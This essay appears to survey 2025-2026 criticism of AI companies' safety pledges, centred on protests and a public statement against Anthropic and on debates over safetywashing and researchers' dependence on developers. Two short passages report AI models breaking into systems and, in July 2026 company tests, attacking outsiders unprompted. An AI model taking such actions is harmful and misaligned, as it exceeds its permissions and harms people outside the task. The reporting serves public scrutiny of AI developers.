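PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. It never accepted the case for relying on the companies, but it has made good use of their promises in its campaigns. In February 2024 its American supporters joined a demonstration outside OpenAI's offices after the company removed a blanket ban on military uses from its rules for customers. On 30 June 2025 about 60 protesters staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London office over the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.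 The letter from sixty parliamentarians followed in August.

The commitments gave protesters a simple, checkable complaint, even though many of them thought the commitments inadequate. It is much easier to show that Google promised a report and released a model without it than to persuade people that AI may end the world.

Some protesters have asked companies for new commitments. In September 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind and asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if its rivals did the same. This would be an if-then commitment that depends on what other companies do.

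By 2026 some former insiders were protesting too. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful ones. One of the speakers was Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic in September had made international news.

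### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before, the Center for AI Safety had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The preamble accepts that Anthropic's rivals are racing towards superintelligence as well. It singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political gain. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the organisers' charges:

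- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February it weakened its responsible scaling policy by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included members of both communities that had first asked developers to behave better. Nate Soares of MIRI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and three leaders of PauseAI signed. So did Rumman Chowdhury, who had criticised Google's powerless ethics council in 2019, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who has long attacked the ideas behind the AI safety movement. Other signatories wanted faster or more open development, including Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as quickly as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging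 Face. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has argued for years that people exaggerate the danger from AI, also signed.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything". The range of their views is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic goes well beyond one faction, but it also limits what they can ask for together. PauseAI wants AI development to stop and Verdon wants it to speed up, and the statement proposes no rule for Anthropic or anyone else.

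The complaint about self-improving AI is well supported. Two weeks earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and contrasted it with Amodei's own calls to slow down. The statement also says that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its pledges. Anthropic did weaken them, but "quietly" is unfair to the February change, because the company published that policy with its reasons.

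The evidence on lobbying is mixed. In October somebody leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. But Anthropic had also backed SB 53, and by the end of November Amodei was asking for a federal law that would let states set stricter rules.

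### Anthropic's answer

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision. Amodei had defended the company in much more detail on 21 October, before the statement appeared, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He named nine decisions from the previous year that he thought had helped safety and hurt the business. They included delaying Mythos, supporting SB 53, refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and adopting biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Claude.

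Calvin's list also had nine items, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, the February policy and the leaked bill. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei regarded four of the items as ordinary business and defended the new policy as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three matters better. One was a letter to Congress in which the company blamed Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back.

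Both lists can be accurate. Anthropic's sacrifices are good evidence that its leaders care about safety, but they do not show whether its strategy makes the world safer. Mowshowitz thinks that depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic could succeed if the task mostly takes care and competent management, but if it takes much more than that, being the best of the companies is not enough.

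In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it can be right for someone to build a technology that threatens everyone because they would do it more safely than their competitors. But he is sure that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei could point to his proposals for legislation, though the latest came eleven days after Soares published his essay.

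### Safetywashing

Critics use the word "safetywashing" for making ordinary or dangerous AI development look better by associating it with safety, much as "ethics washing" described the ethics boards and principles of the 2010s. In a narrower technical sense, the word means presenting general gains in capability as progress on safety. A 2024 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a company could report better scores for a more powerful model without having done any safety work.

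Pledges may also help a company's reputation. A researcher who would never join an arms race might join a company that has promised to stop when necessary. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes a gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its conduct. Thompson's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) argues that Anthropic's sincere belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. If Thompson is right, the staff's sincerity is little protection, because people who think their company's success is good for the world will see less conflict between profit and safety.

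Defenders of the commitments can answer that the same promises give outsiders a standard to use against the company. When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in its responsible scaling policy, there was a public argument that would not have happened without the policy. This defense is weaker for people who had already joined the company or invested in it because of the commitment.

### Did the pledges narrow the field's attention?

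Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that since its first policy Anthropic has concentrated on possible catastrophes and neglected harm from present systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors (*AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition*, AI Now Institute). Criminals have used Claude for fraud and, according to security researchers, to steal Mexican government data. Khlaaf saw the February rewrite of the policy as Anthropic dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was "open for business".

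The joint pledges give her some support, since the White House commitments of 2023 covered bias and privacy but the four layers of the 2026 accord do not. Companies have other policies on everyday misuse, and a framework for a few severe dangers can set more definite thresholds than one that covers every harm. Still, governments have mostly legislated on those severe dangers, so the choice to focus on them has had lasting effects.

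The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different objection. They argue that safety is not a property of a model. Whether a model-written email is fraudulent, for example, depends on who sends it and why, information the model often lacks. They would put more effort into defences outside the model, such as email filters and better-protected computers. Their argument works well for fraud but less well for the break-ins of July 2026, when models in a company's own tests attacked outsiders without any user asking them to.

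Others think that companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (404 Media, *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*). Within days, Amodei (2025) stressed in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril". Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits poorly with Sacks's theory, because the law's main burden falls on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

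### Can the field judge companies it depends on?

Safety researchers depend on the companies for access to unreleased models, and many would like to work for them. An evaluator who criticises a company too harshly may lose both that access and the chance of a job. The risk is greatest in the parts of the field that the commitments created, because a test of internal monitoring is of little use unless a company gives the tester access. Researchers who own shares in a developer also have a financial reason to view it favourably.

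The events of 2026 are evidence that AI companies have not completely captured the safety movement. METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation but still called one of the company's risk reports far from adequate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows consider it the "most likely company to get everyone killed". But the bluntest critics are usually people who have left a company or never needed its help, and they see less of the evidence than METR does.

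Some of those who left now work on checking AI companies from outside. Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, founded an institute for auditing frontier AI. Both bring their organisations useful experience of how the companies work, and neither depends on OpenAI for a job.
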